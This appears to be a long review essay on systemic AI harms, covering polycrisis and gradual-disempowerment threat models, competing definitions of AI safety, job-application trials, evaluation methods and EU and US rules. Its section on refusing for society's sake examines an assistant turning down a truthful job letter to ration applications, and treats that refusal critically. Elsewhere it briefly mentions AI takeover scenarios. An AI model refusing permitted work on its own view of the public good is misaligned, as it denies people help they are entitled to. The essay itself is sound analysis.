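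Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes an argument closer to Kasirzadeh's. On this account, AI causes several harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and greater inequality, which interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. The total damage is then large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Society's capacity to respond is the easiest way to understand the second step. Suppose an agency can deal with ten emergencies a month. Cyberattacks cause eight, and accidents cause another eight. The agency could handle either problem alone, but together they leave six emergencies a month without a response. Bales gives the example of the Covid pandemic, which left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. He also argues that inequality can cause unrest, that rich people may be protected from harm and so have less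 reason to prevent it, and that disinformation can make it harder to agree on what to do.

Bales describes three possible outcomes for the third step. A few people or states could gain extreme power. Institutions could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could change course. Or a society in crisis could fail to stop an AI takeover that it would otherwise have resisted.

| Argument | Steps with some evidence | Steps without direct evidence |
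|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh: accumulative risk | AI contributes to several kinds of harm | The harms weaken society past a critical point, and a shock then causes irreversible collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | AI takes over some human work, and institutions respond to people they depend on | AI replaces people in most important roles, and they cannot regain their influence |
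| Bales: polycrisis | AI causes several harms, and one crisis can use up the capacity to handle another | AI's harms combine on a large enough scale, and the damage is permanent |

The evidence is strongest for the early steps of Bales's argument. When he finished his paper in February 2025, he could still describe language models' hacking skills as rudimentary, but the 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes those steps easier to accept. The evidence that institutions serve the people they depend on is mostly indirect. For example, some political scientists argue that governments with oil revenue are less accountable because they need less tax, but others dispute this.

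Evidence for one of these arguments need not support another. Bales and Kasirzadeh expect harms to pile up and weaken society, but the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen while society is orderly and growing richer.

Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help. He acknowledges, for example, that AI might strengthen cyber defences, or that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation. Leaving these out is a reasonable way to look for dangers, as when NASA considers how a space mission could fail, but it cannot show how probable the catastrophe is.

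### Time to correct mistakes

When harm builds up slowly, people have time to notice and respond. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases used in aerosols and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. Congress required safer cars after Nader's campaign, and New York's regulators intervened when a hospital tool disadvantaged Black patients. Courts can also order an employer to stop using a biased tool.

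Markets can correct some problems without a law. An employer who learns nothing from applicants' letters can give them a short paid task instead. AI companies that need new human knowledge have a reason to pay for it, and in 2024 OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow to use its content. Kallel and El Louadi argue that people have predicted mental decline since Socrates criticised writing, and that individuals and institutions adapted each time. They accept that AI may be different because it can replace reasoning, but they think this record should make people more sceptical of new alarms.

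These are good reasons not to assume that a slow harm can't be stopped. But correcting one can take decades. Health experts objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the United States did not finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996. Agreements between companies may also fail to preserve people's willingness to contribute. *Good Question!* cites a study of the photography website Unsplash, where contributors uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures became part of an AI training dataset.

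The deeper disagreement is whether the harm will weaken the institutions that are supposed to correct it. A court can compensate victims of a faulty product, but it will do so more slowly if AI-generated claims overwhelm it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments might also lose some of their reason to respond to voters. So far, Schmitz and colleagues have found moderate effects in public services, which supports the view that institutions can cope. But their cases cover only a few years and do not show what would happen if AI replaced most human work.

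### Predictions that could fail

Scenarios of gradual catastrophe are also hard to falsify. If society looks healthy, a believer can say the damage has not reached the critical point, and if it looks unhealthy, they can say the damage has begun. The scenario could still be true, but neither observation should make anyone more confident in it.

Kallel and El Louadi make the claim of knowledge collapse easier to test by describing findings that would seriously undermine the mechanism in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. One is that public contributions do not fall where people use AI heavily, after accounting for discussions that moved elsewhere. Others are that people use the time they save to produce more public knowledge, or that AI adds as much general knowledge as it displaces. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would also be easier to test if its supporters predicted, for instance, that governments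 would become less responsive to workers as governments relied less on taxes from wages.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) complains that people often use "complexity" as a rhetorical label for difficulty or uncertainty. He reserves the word for systems whose parts adapt to one another so that nobody can predict the whole from the parts. His own paper is open to a similar complaint, because he argues that regulation often moves harm to places where it is harder to see but measures no case in which this happened. A fall in observed harm after a new rule would be consistent with his theory, since the harm might have moved. To test the claim, someone would have to specify in advance where the harm should reappear.

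### What complexity theory can guide

Kolt and colleagues argue that complexity theory can help governments decide where to look, when to act and how to design rules under uncertainty, though they do not claim it can forecast exactly how AI will affect society.

One proposal is to look first at how closely systems are connected. A power cut can cause an internet outage, which can cause further power cuts. Similarly, if 20 hospitals rely on the same AI model, one fault could affect them all, while a fault in a system that one hospital uses in isolation will probably do less damage. An inspector could check for this by mapping which services share a model and which have a backup.

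Kolt and colleagues also argue for early action on a large enough scale, even when information is limited. In a pandemic, a lockdown works best before the disease has spread widely. If cases double every week, 100 cases become 1,600 in four weeks. By the time officials know exactly how dangerous the disease is, it may be too late to contain it. They also recommend that governments change rules as they learn more and use risk thresholds suited to complex systems.

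This reply falls short in its comparison with pandemics. Health officials can count infections and estimate how fast a disease is spreading, but nobody has measured the elasticity of effort on which knowledge collapse depends, or found the critical point in Kasirzadeh's account. Early action against the wrong threat can also do harm. A moratorium on accurate medical advice, for example, would hurt patients now to prevent a collapse that might never happen. Complexity theory can explain why waiting may be dangerous, but a regulator also needs a model of the particular feedback loop and measurements to test it.

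Flexible rules do not solve this problem by themselves. Kolt and colleagues compared four governance frameworks and found that they allow for changes without specifying what information should prompt them. The researchers do not necessarily consider this a defect, since detailed rules cannot anticipate everything. But when officials can easily change a rule, they can also easily abandon it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the four frameworks, the October 2023 US executive order on AI. The order was adaptable, but its revocation does not show that the government had learned anything new about the risks.

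## How widely safety should be defined

A loss of shared knowledge, or a labour market in which every employer uses the same screening tool, could be a serious problem without being an AI safety problem. Critics of user-centred safety often argue that a systemic effect matters and conclude from this that safety researchers should work on it. But someone can think biased hiring is a grave injustice and still want lawyers rather than safety engineers to deal with it.

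Guidance that defines safety broadly can still focus on a narrow set of harms. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), a guide for teams that deploy AI agents, defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, but concentrates on harm to users.

The choice of word can still have consequences. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that the agency responsible for physical safety in American workplaces also had to prevent discrimination. The agency can leave discrimination alone because a separate commission enforces the law against it. A narrow definition of AI safety would do as little damage if somebody with similar powers dealt with everything it left out, but it is doubtful that anyone inside AI companies does. Silva and Oduro say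 they used a narrow definition to count research papers because that definition determines which risks trigger action under companies' safety frameworks.

### How the word has widened

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of the meanings of words about harm. A word creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases, and horizontally when they apply it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later crept vertically to include single or unintentional acts, and horizontally to include the behaviour of adults at work.

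In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened. They start from safety science, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Writers on AI have extended this definition horizontally to other kinds of harm, including existential risks and systemic injustices such as biased hiring, and vertically to milder effects on health, such as low mood or dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli attribute this partly to the technology itself, since older systems were less complex and had less reach into society.

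History cannot settle what "safety" should mean now, partly because the answer depends on where the history starts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were worried about superintelligent machines. In that account, the field began with existential risk, and concerns such as biased hiring came later. The engineering definition has also changed, with safety engineers adding environmental damage fairly recently.

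Fearnley and Habli identify both good and bad effects of widening the definition of safety, but do not say whether it is good or bad overall. One benefit is that risk assessors are more likely to notice how different harms combine. Another is that when "safety" can mean several things, developers have to specify in their safety cases which harms they considered and whom they protected. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

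If AI safety covers every bad outcome, researchers may do none of their work well, and they have already divided into factions over which harms count. Using "safety" vaguely also makes "safetywashing" easier, in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. For instance, if every false answer is a safety problem, a company can present any gain in accuracy as a gain in safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept "operationally meaningless".

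### Which harms count?

Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York would limit safety to physical and psychological harm and assign social, political and economic harm to AI ethics. They say a safety engineer has to identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and judge whether the risk is acceptable. They doubt that anyone can do this for systemic harms, which develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy.

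Proponents of a wider definition of safety think engineers could assess psychological harm, because psychologists have developed ways to measure distress. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also provides a legal precedent by defining harm as physical or psychological. Under the wider definition, even frustration would count as harm, but a system would be unsafe only if the risk was unacceptable, so a chatbot that sometimes annoys people could still be considered safe.

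The argument about methods may not hold for long. Rismani and colleagues have already included the loss of creative diversity in a hazard analysis, although they did not estimate its probability. Fearnley and colleagues' definition also restricts only the kinds of harm that count, not their causes. They discuss Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner, and exhausted clinicians give worse care. This harm is psychological and physical, so it falls within the definition even if Dora never gives a patient a bad answer. The definition therefore covers many systemic effects, but it excludes damage to people's money, rights and institutions.

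In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a much wider definition. They count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. They reject the ideas that the field is mainly about future catastrophes and that it is a branch of safety engineering.

They judge a definition partly by whether it explains what the field's central research projects have in common. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because it learned from text containing both, and a definition limited to catastrophes would hide this shared cause. A definition limited to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether advanced AI would have reasons to seek power.

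The second test is whether the definition helps to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine one research community that chooses projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and others that also require a project to concern catastrophes or to use engineering methods. They argue that either requirement makes a community less effective because it rules out some useful projects in advance.

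A community that always chose the most useful project would, almost by definition, do at least as well as one choosing from a shorter list. But real researchers don't know which project is most useful, and they need shared methods and colleagues who can spot their mistakes. A field that specialises in some harms is not less useful because it leaves others to different fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are more convincing when they recommend that researchers on social and catastrophic harms publish in the same places, and that companies stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams, because people can share findings while doing different jobs.

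Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leaves out questions of power and legitimacy, which they say do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. It also leaves out work that mainly aims to secure justice for people whom AI has already harmed or to promote human flourishing. Yet their introduction lists "private concentration of power and resources" among the topics that clearly belong to safety. One way to reconcile the two statements is to say that safety covers the harm a powerful company does, but not whether the company is entitled to its power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also accept that one project can belong to several fields.

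### Who can see the harm?

In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, focuses more on what the word "safe" can hide than on where the field's boundary lies. Deepak P. argues that governments and companies mostly use the word to mean that nothing visibly goes wrong, but structural harm is often invisible. For example, a rejected job applicant may have no evidence that a hiring tool was biased. The tool can then pass as safe, which gives it a "veneer of safety" that makes it harder to challenge.

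Deepak P. therefore wants developers to be more transparent in three ways. They could disclose a system's code and training data, the objectives they gave it (such as cutting costs), or the reasons for each of its decisions. The 2023 US executive order required developers to share safety results with the government, which falls short of all three.

The evidence that a narrow idea of safety has already influenced the law is weaker. Deepak P. compares the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act with a press release from December 2023, and a press release is a poor guide to what a law requires. Some official uses of "safety" were also broad at the time. Fearnley and Habli point out that the British government's AI Safety Institute included systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among its concerns. Still, the warning about labels is sound whichever definition people adopt. A narrow label can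 be honest if its limits are clear, as with "contains no nuts" on a cake, which nobody takes to mean that the cake is healthy.

In the position paper *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that auditors should pay more attention to users. The paper concerns assistants that adapt to each user over time. Auditors usually test a model with no memory of earlier conversations, and they assume that members of a group experience harm in the same way and that this experience doesn't change. But someone who at first likes getting recipes from her own culture may later feel that the assistant has reduced her to a stereotype.

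Cha suggests letting users mark a reply as harmful during a conversation and optionally explain why. They could also adopt, change or reject other people's descriptions of harm. This would save them some work, which matters because people poorly served by an assistant's defaults would otherwise have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves. Users could also refuse personalisation altogether.

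The proposal extends the period that auditors consider, but Cha limits it to harms that users can recognise and report. It would miss harm to users who enjoy an assistant's flattery. There may be many of them, since Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average.

### Three cases

The four positions disagree more about some cases than others. In one hypothetical case, a chatbot keeps agreeing with a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him, until he stops leaving his flat. In a second, ten employers use the same screening model, which wrongly rejects the same qualified applicants every time. In a third, three companies supply the models used in most schools, courts and newsrooms, but none has yet abused its position.

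| Position | Chatbot that worsens a crisis | Screening model shared by ten employers | Power held by three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearnley and colleagues | Safety | Mostly ethics | Ethics |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Safety | Safety | Safety only so far as it concerns harm |
| Deepak P. | Safety, if the harm is visible | A harm that the label "safe" may hide | A position that the label "safe" may protect |
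| Cha | A harm that users should help identify | Outside the audit, because applicants aren't users | Outside the audit, though users should gain power |

All four could cover the frightened man's case. Fearnley and colleagues cite a similar but more serious allegation from a 2024 lawsuit, in which a mother said that a Character.ai chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company denied the allegations. Ifländer and colleagues would put emotional harm in a separate category, "affective safety", along with damage to relationships. But developers who focus on catastrophes may leave such cases out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that some definitions omit the psychological harm from sycophancy to keep the analysis focused on specific hazards. Cha's method might also fail in this case, because a man who believes the chatbot is his only ally is unlikely to report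 it.

These accounts of safety differ on the shared screening model. Fearnley and colleagues could include it if repeated rejection made applicants ill, but illness would be a strange measure of the harm, because an applicant who stayed cheerful would have lost the same ten chances as one who became depressed. Deepak P.'s third kind of transparency would help an applicant challenge one employer's decision, but it would not reveal that nine other employers used the same model.

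The power of the three companies is hard to fit into any definition of safety based on harm. Someone might object that nobody elected them, and the companies could point to an excellent safety record. That record would be relevant to how they had used their power but not to whether they should have it, which could be wrong even if they had harmed no one. Competition authorities and legislatures seem better placed than safety researchers to answer the objection.

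A narrow definition of safety makes sense for a test, and a wider one for a list of a company's responsibilities. An engineer cannot test for an unspecified bad effect on society. Kroll and colleagues describe safety as the engineering effort to prevent "defined undesired behaviors", and they want that effort to cover whole sociotechnical systems. A company could state which harms its safety tests cover, which they don't, and who is responsible for the rest. If it doesn't assign that responsibility, the remaining harms may be labeled "ethics" and nobody will have to address them.

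### Refusing for society's sake

Suppose the developer of an AI assistant accepts responsibility for the combined effect of all the job application letters the assistant helps write. A woman asks for help with an application in which every statement is true, and the assistant refuses because employers already have too many applications to read.

Her letter would harm nobody by itself, yet she bears the whole burden of the refusal while other people benefit. Fewer letters may also not be better, since some of the extra ones come from people who would otherwise have struggled to apply. The developer has imposed its view of the public good on her through a policy she had no say in and probably cannot appeal.

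The developer is overriding a person's choice for the good of others, which many liberals would allow a government to do but not necessarily a company. Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for her own good, so the term better describes a chatbot that ends a conversation because it has become bad for the user. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which considers AI designed to promote human flourishing, raises both problems. It asks when a system may resist what a user wants, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing.

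Anthropic has tried to balance these concerns in its guidance for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces. The company wants Claude's work to be good for society as well as for the people it acts for. But the guidance also warns against refusing reasonable requests because of highly unlikely harms, and against giving people a weaker answer without telling them why. It suggests imagining two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy or paternalistic ones. This is a sensible check on a single answer, but it would be less useful for job applications, where the reporter looking for harm would find nothing wrong with any one letter.

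Refusal can also mean taking sides. *Blind Refusal* (2026) collects cases in which language models refused to help people get round rules that the researchers considered unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Such a refusal helps whoever made the rule. Because people will disagree about which rules deserve obedience, a company has reason to be careful about deciding for everyone.

A developer might reply that it can't avoid influencing society, because writing millions of letters is also a choice. This is true, and few people object when a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb. In that case the possible harm is severe, nearly everyone agrees that it is harm, and one answer could cause it, but none of these conditions holds for the letter.

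The refusal will achieve little if applicants can choose among many assistants, because the woman will use another one. If only a few companies offer assistants and all of them refuse, the refusal will work, but those companies will in effect be making a law.

Some researchers want to reduce this dependence on a few companies' judgment. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on a meeting of more than 45 specialists, many of whom favoured open models and decentralised oversight. Outsiders can inspect open models, and developers can adapt safety tools to their own languages and cultures. This openness might make refusals less uniform and easier to challenge, but it would not limit the total number of letters.

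### Remedies that leave people a choice

A capacity limit reduces the total number of requests without requiring anyone to judge them individually. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for 20 of the same 100 jobs. Each employer receives an average of 200 applications and can read them all carefully. With AI assistants, each person applies for 60 jobs, and the average rises to 600.

Now suppose half the applicants use one company's assistant, and the company makes it refuse to write letters. If those applicants go back to 20 applications each, employers will still receive 400, twice as many as they can read carefully. The company's users will also compete with people who apply for three times as many jobs. If the recruitment site instead limits everyone to 20 applications, employers will receive 200 again, and each applicant can decide which 20 to send.

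The limit isn't perfectly neutral, because somebody has to choose the number. Limits on conversations need more care. Fearnley and colleagues suggest limiting how much people, especially children, can interact with a chatbot, to reduce psychological harm from toxic replies. But an automatic limit could cut off someone in a crisis.

Disclosure restricts people even less, and it suits the problem of employers sharing a screening model. If job advertisements named the screening product, applicants could look for employers that used a different one, and auditors could count how many employers relied on the same model. Disclosure would do much less to reduce the flood of letters, because each applicant would still gain by using an assistant.

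Public rules can bind every company at once, so no developer loses customers by being the only one to comply. They also restrict people, but voters can remove the politicians who make them, and courts can hear complaints. Such rules may have no good substitute in the case of the three companies with too much power, since refusing individual requests would not make any of them less powerful. But public rules can be slow or unjust.

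The frightened man cannot wait for a new law, and the developer has to decide in advance how its chatbot will answer him. The developer has more right to make this decision than to ration job applications, because the danger is serious and falls on the person in the conversation. The chatbot also has options besides agreeing with him or refusing to talk. It can say that it sees no evidence that his neighbours are spying on him, suggest someone he could call, and let him keep talking.

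## How effects beyond the user are measured and regulated

A cap on applications, or a rule that employers must name their screening software, might help applicants. The usual way to test this is a randomised trial, in which researchers give a treatment to randomly chosen people and compare them with the rest. An ordinary trial can be badly misleading when the effects spread to people outside the treated group.

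### Trials in which one person's gain is another's loss

Researchers running an ordinary trial assume that treating one person does not change anyone else's outcome. When it does, statisticians call this interference. The assumption is safe for a blood pressure drug, because one patient's pill does not affect another patient's blood pressure. It fails for many vaccines, which also protect unvaccinated neighbours, and when people compete for the same jobs.

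Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work in a city with 300 vacancies. Researchers pick 500 of them at random and give them a job-application assistant. Employers hire 180 of the people with the assistant (36%) and 120 of those without it (24%), so the trial shows a gain of 12 percentage points. But employers would have filled all 300 vacancies anyway, and without the trial each applicant's average chance of being hired would have been 30%. Half of the measured gain therefore consists of jobs that the comparison group lost. A larger trial of the same kind would reduce random error but would not remove this bias.

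Researchers can detect the problem by randomising twice. They first draw at random the share of jobseekers in each city who will get the assistant, and then choose the individuals at random. If the assistant only moves jobs from one applicant to another, the results might look like this:

| Share of jobseekers with the assistant | Hired, with assistant | Hired, without assistant | Hired, everyone |
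|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 40% | 26.7% | 30% |
| 50% | 36% | 24% | 30% |
| 75% | 32.7% | 21.8% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | – | 30% |

In every city where only some applicants have the assistant, those who have it are 50% more likely to find work than those who don't. But applicants without it do worse than applicants in cities where nobody has it, and applicants in cities where everyone has it do no better than those in cities where nobody does.

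Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* to study job placement assistance for young, educated jobseekers in France. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers assigned to the programme at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After eight months, jobseekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job than those who were not assigned to it.

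An ordinary trial would have ended there and counted as a success. But the gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers outside the programme. This displacement was worst in weak labour markets and where the jobseekers competed mainly with other educated workers. Crepon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

The programme did not involve AI, so the result provides little evidence about how many jobs a writing assistant moves from one applicant to another. It does show that displacement can cancel most of the benefit of helping people look for work. The online experiment in which Wiles and colleagues helped jobseekers with their writing was not designed to rule this out. An assistant could also make letters less informative, which would be worse than displacement alone. Comparing cities at 100% with cities at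 0% would reveal that too, if researchers also recorded how well the new employees performed.

This kind of trial is hard to run on AI. Its precision depends largely on the number of separate markets, and if Crepon and colleagues' 235 had been spread evenly, each share would have had only 47. Freelancers on one website may compete with people all over the world, which leaves a single market. Researchers could divide it by type of work, with different shares for translators and web designers, as long as few people do both. But jobseekers in the comparison group can use another company's assistant. For trust in elections, the equivalent of a market is a whole country, and there may be no similar country to compare it with.

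### Three layers of evaluation

Trials are only one way to look beyond the model. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided safety evaluations into three layers. False information was their main example:

- **Capability.** Evaluators test the AI system and its components, for instance by measuring how often it makes false statements.
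- **Human interaction.** Evaluators study people using the system. Whether a false statement misleads anyone depends on who reads it and whether the application labels it as AI-generated.
- **Systemic impact.** Evaluators study the society, economy or natural environment around the system. Whether false statements damage public knowledge depends partly on whether people have fact-checkers and other sources they trust.

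For the job-application assistant, an evaluator could ask how often it invents a qualification, how often applicants notice, and whether employers still learn anything from letters. Different teams can work on all three layers at once. The framework draws on system safety, the discipline behind the STPA method of hazard analysis. All its authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the argument for looking beyond the model also has supporters inside a leading AI company.

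Weidinger and colleagues collected all the evaluations of generative AI they knew of by 10 October 2023 and found few in the second and third layers. Even the first layer had large gaps. Of the 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 covered only text, and 17% measured associations between gender and occupation.

A more systematic search had similar results. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published by mid-December 2023. Most examined a model's behaviour in isolation, although studies of interaction and systemic impact were more common for some risks, such as socioeconomic and environmental harm. Rauh and colleagues suggest several reasons for the focus on models in isolation: AI practitioners know and like automated benchmarks, companies report them when they announce a model, and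 outsiders can usually send questions to a model but cannot inspect its training data.

These counts are nearly three years old, and the two teams shared members. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* also reports that most safety evaluations test individual responses, and that those with human subjects or longer conversations often assume a malicious user. But it cites Weidinger and colleagues for the first claim, so it is only partly independent evidence. Kempermann and colleagues observed a similar pattern in 2025, which suggests that it has lasted.

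The number of evaluations is also a crude measure of what people know. A list of 500 prompts and an experiment in 235 labour markets would each count as one evaluation, although the experiment would reveal far more about systemic effects. The more serious difference is that a developer can run the prompts overnight before releasing a model, while an experiment like the French one takes many months and needs the product to be in use.

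Someone also has to carry out the evaluations. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on the experience of transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals to recommend institutions for this, along with metrics that reflect real-world performance and are repeatedly refined. In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) write that the job of adapting general lists of harms often falls to the sectors that use AI, and they doubt that poorly funded sectors, such as education, can do it without help.

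Kennedy and Vargas Campos also argue that a general list can misjudge a school. Pupils accept more surveillance by teachers than adults would accept from strangers, but they also need room to make mistakes without lasting consequences. The two therefore want each community to rework such lists in its own terms. This should improve evaluations of how people interact with a system. It would help less in evaluating systemic impact, because even a teacher who knows her school well cannot tell whether its tutoring software is making pupils' essays more alike across 1,000 schools.

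### Monitoring, incident reports and simulation

Population monitoring measures an outcome, such as how many jobseekers find work, across a whole population over time, and can reveal effects too small to see in individuals. Suppose a new tool cuts the share of jobseekers who find work within three months from 30% to 29.5%. In a random sample of 1,000 people, chance typically moves the figure by about 1.5 percentage points, so the fall would go unnoticed. Among a million people, chance moves it by only about 0.05 points, so the fall would be obvious.

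If employment fell after an AI tool spread, the cause would not be obvious, because a mild recession could have the same effect. An analyst could check whether employment fell more sharply in occupations where employers adopted the tool early, but those occupations may differ in other ways. The analyst would also need records from before the tool arrived, which nobody can collect afterwards. Usage studies by OpenAI and Anthropic cover huge numbers of conversations, but they do not track what later happened to the users or to the people they competed with.

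Incident databases collect reports of particular cases in which AI caused harm or may have done so, which makes them good at revealing kinds of harm that nobody had thought to measure. Two cases in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* would be easy to record: the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026, and the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used a Character.ai chatbot heavily. Each has a date, a named system and an identifiable victim. Repeated rejection by a shared screening model would be harder to record, because the applicant has only the rejection emails to report.

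Hoffmann (2025) writes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that incidents have surged as AI use has spread, and that this suggests current prevention may be falling short. That may be true, but a count of incidents cannot show it without a measure of use. If use quadruples while incidents triple, the number of incidents per use has fallen by a quarter. The count can also rise because journalists have become more interested, and it will stay low for harms that victims do not recognise.

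Simulation lets researchers compare situations they could never arrange in reality, such as a labour market in which every employer uses the same screening method and an identical one in which none does. They can also test a rule before it takes effect. But a simulation can only produce effects that follow from the behaviour researchers build into it. Galdin and Silbert's simulation of freelance hiring, for example, could not show the burden of reading extra proposals.

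These methods are most useful together. A simulation might predict that some qualified people will get no interviews if many employers use the same screening model. To check, an analyst would need to link each person's applications across employers. No single employer can do this, but a large recruitment site might be able to. If the pattern appears, the site could test whether the shared model is responsible by offering different screening models to employers in randomly chosen regions.

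### What European law covers

European legislators have already required some companies to look for effects beyond the user. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and "society as a whole", but only if the risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

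The condition about capabilities may exclude much of the harm from job applications. A small, old model can write a decent cover letter, so the flood of letters does not obviously depend on the abilities of the most advanced models. The definition also mentions a model's reach, and a lawyer could argue that the most capable models are among the most widely used, but reach alone would not satisfy the condition about capabilities.

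Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories to the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of these, manipulation comes closest to accumulative harm, because it can affect large populations through many small acts of persuasion. Signatories are also expected to look for other systemic risks, but they have considerable discretion over which ones to pursue.

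Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services at least once a year, even if no one has shown that a particular post harmed a particular person. The assessments must cover how the design, functioning and use of the services could affect fundamental rights, civic debate, elections, public health and people's well-being, among other things.

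| Rules | Who must follow them | Societal harm | Accumulative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Included in the definition | Only if specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Code of Practice | Developers that sign the safety chapter | Partly, mainly through manipulation | Partly, with discretion over unnamed risks |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Elections, civic debate and rights | Yes, because the assessment covers the whole service |

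Article 34 applies to an AI assistant only if it is part of a very large platform or counts as a search engine. LinkedIn is on the list of very large platforms, so it has to assess whether its service creates discrimination, which is a fundamental rights issue. But the article does not mention a labour market in which application letters are no longer informative, and it does not cover a screening company that sells only to employers.

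There has been little enforcement, especially for harms without identifiable victims. The European Commission's powers to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, including software that ranks job applicants, do not apply yet. The Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data, not for a bad risk assessment. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok, its built-in AI system, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. That case tests how Article 34 applies to generative AI, though its most obvious victims are easy to identify. An investigation of TikTok's handling of election risks, which began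 in December 2024 after Romania's presidential vote was annulled, deals more directly with societal harm.

### American laws and everyday harm

Critics often complain that American policy concentrates on AI catastrophes and neglects everyday harms. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs made a version of this complaint in Objection's *The AI Algorithm That Rejected You Answers to No One*. She accepted that fears of an AI takeover are fair but worried that they distract people from the jobs, flats and loans that applicants are losing now.

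The complaint is too sweeping as a description of American law. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects that include deepfakes and biased decisions as well as rogue AI. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. The GUARD Act, a federal bill described in Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors.

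The complaint fits California's SB 53 much better. This 2025 law covers developers of the most advanced models and defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident". The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) lists the law's main features as safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and penalties. The article objects that although companies must report a catastrophe within 15 days, no public body has the power to respond.

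Those two words exclude most accumulative harm, however large. An assistant that seriously injured 12,000 users a week, each in a different conversation, would have caused thousands of separate incidents. The law also lists the kinds of conduct that count, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so a hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million people would not qualify.

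Other proposals use similar thresholds. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supports defines critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill would limit when people can sue developers for these harms. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in a draft federal bill that Anthropic supports, and treats them as permission to kill up to 50 people. That reading is unfair because a threshold for special safety rules does not make smaller harms lawful, though it does determine which harms developers must plan for.

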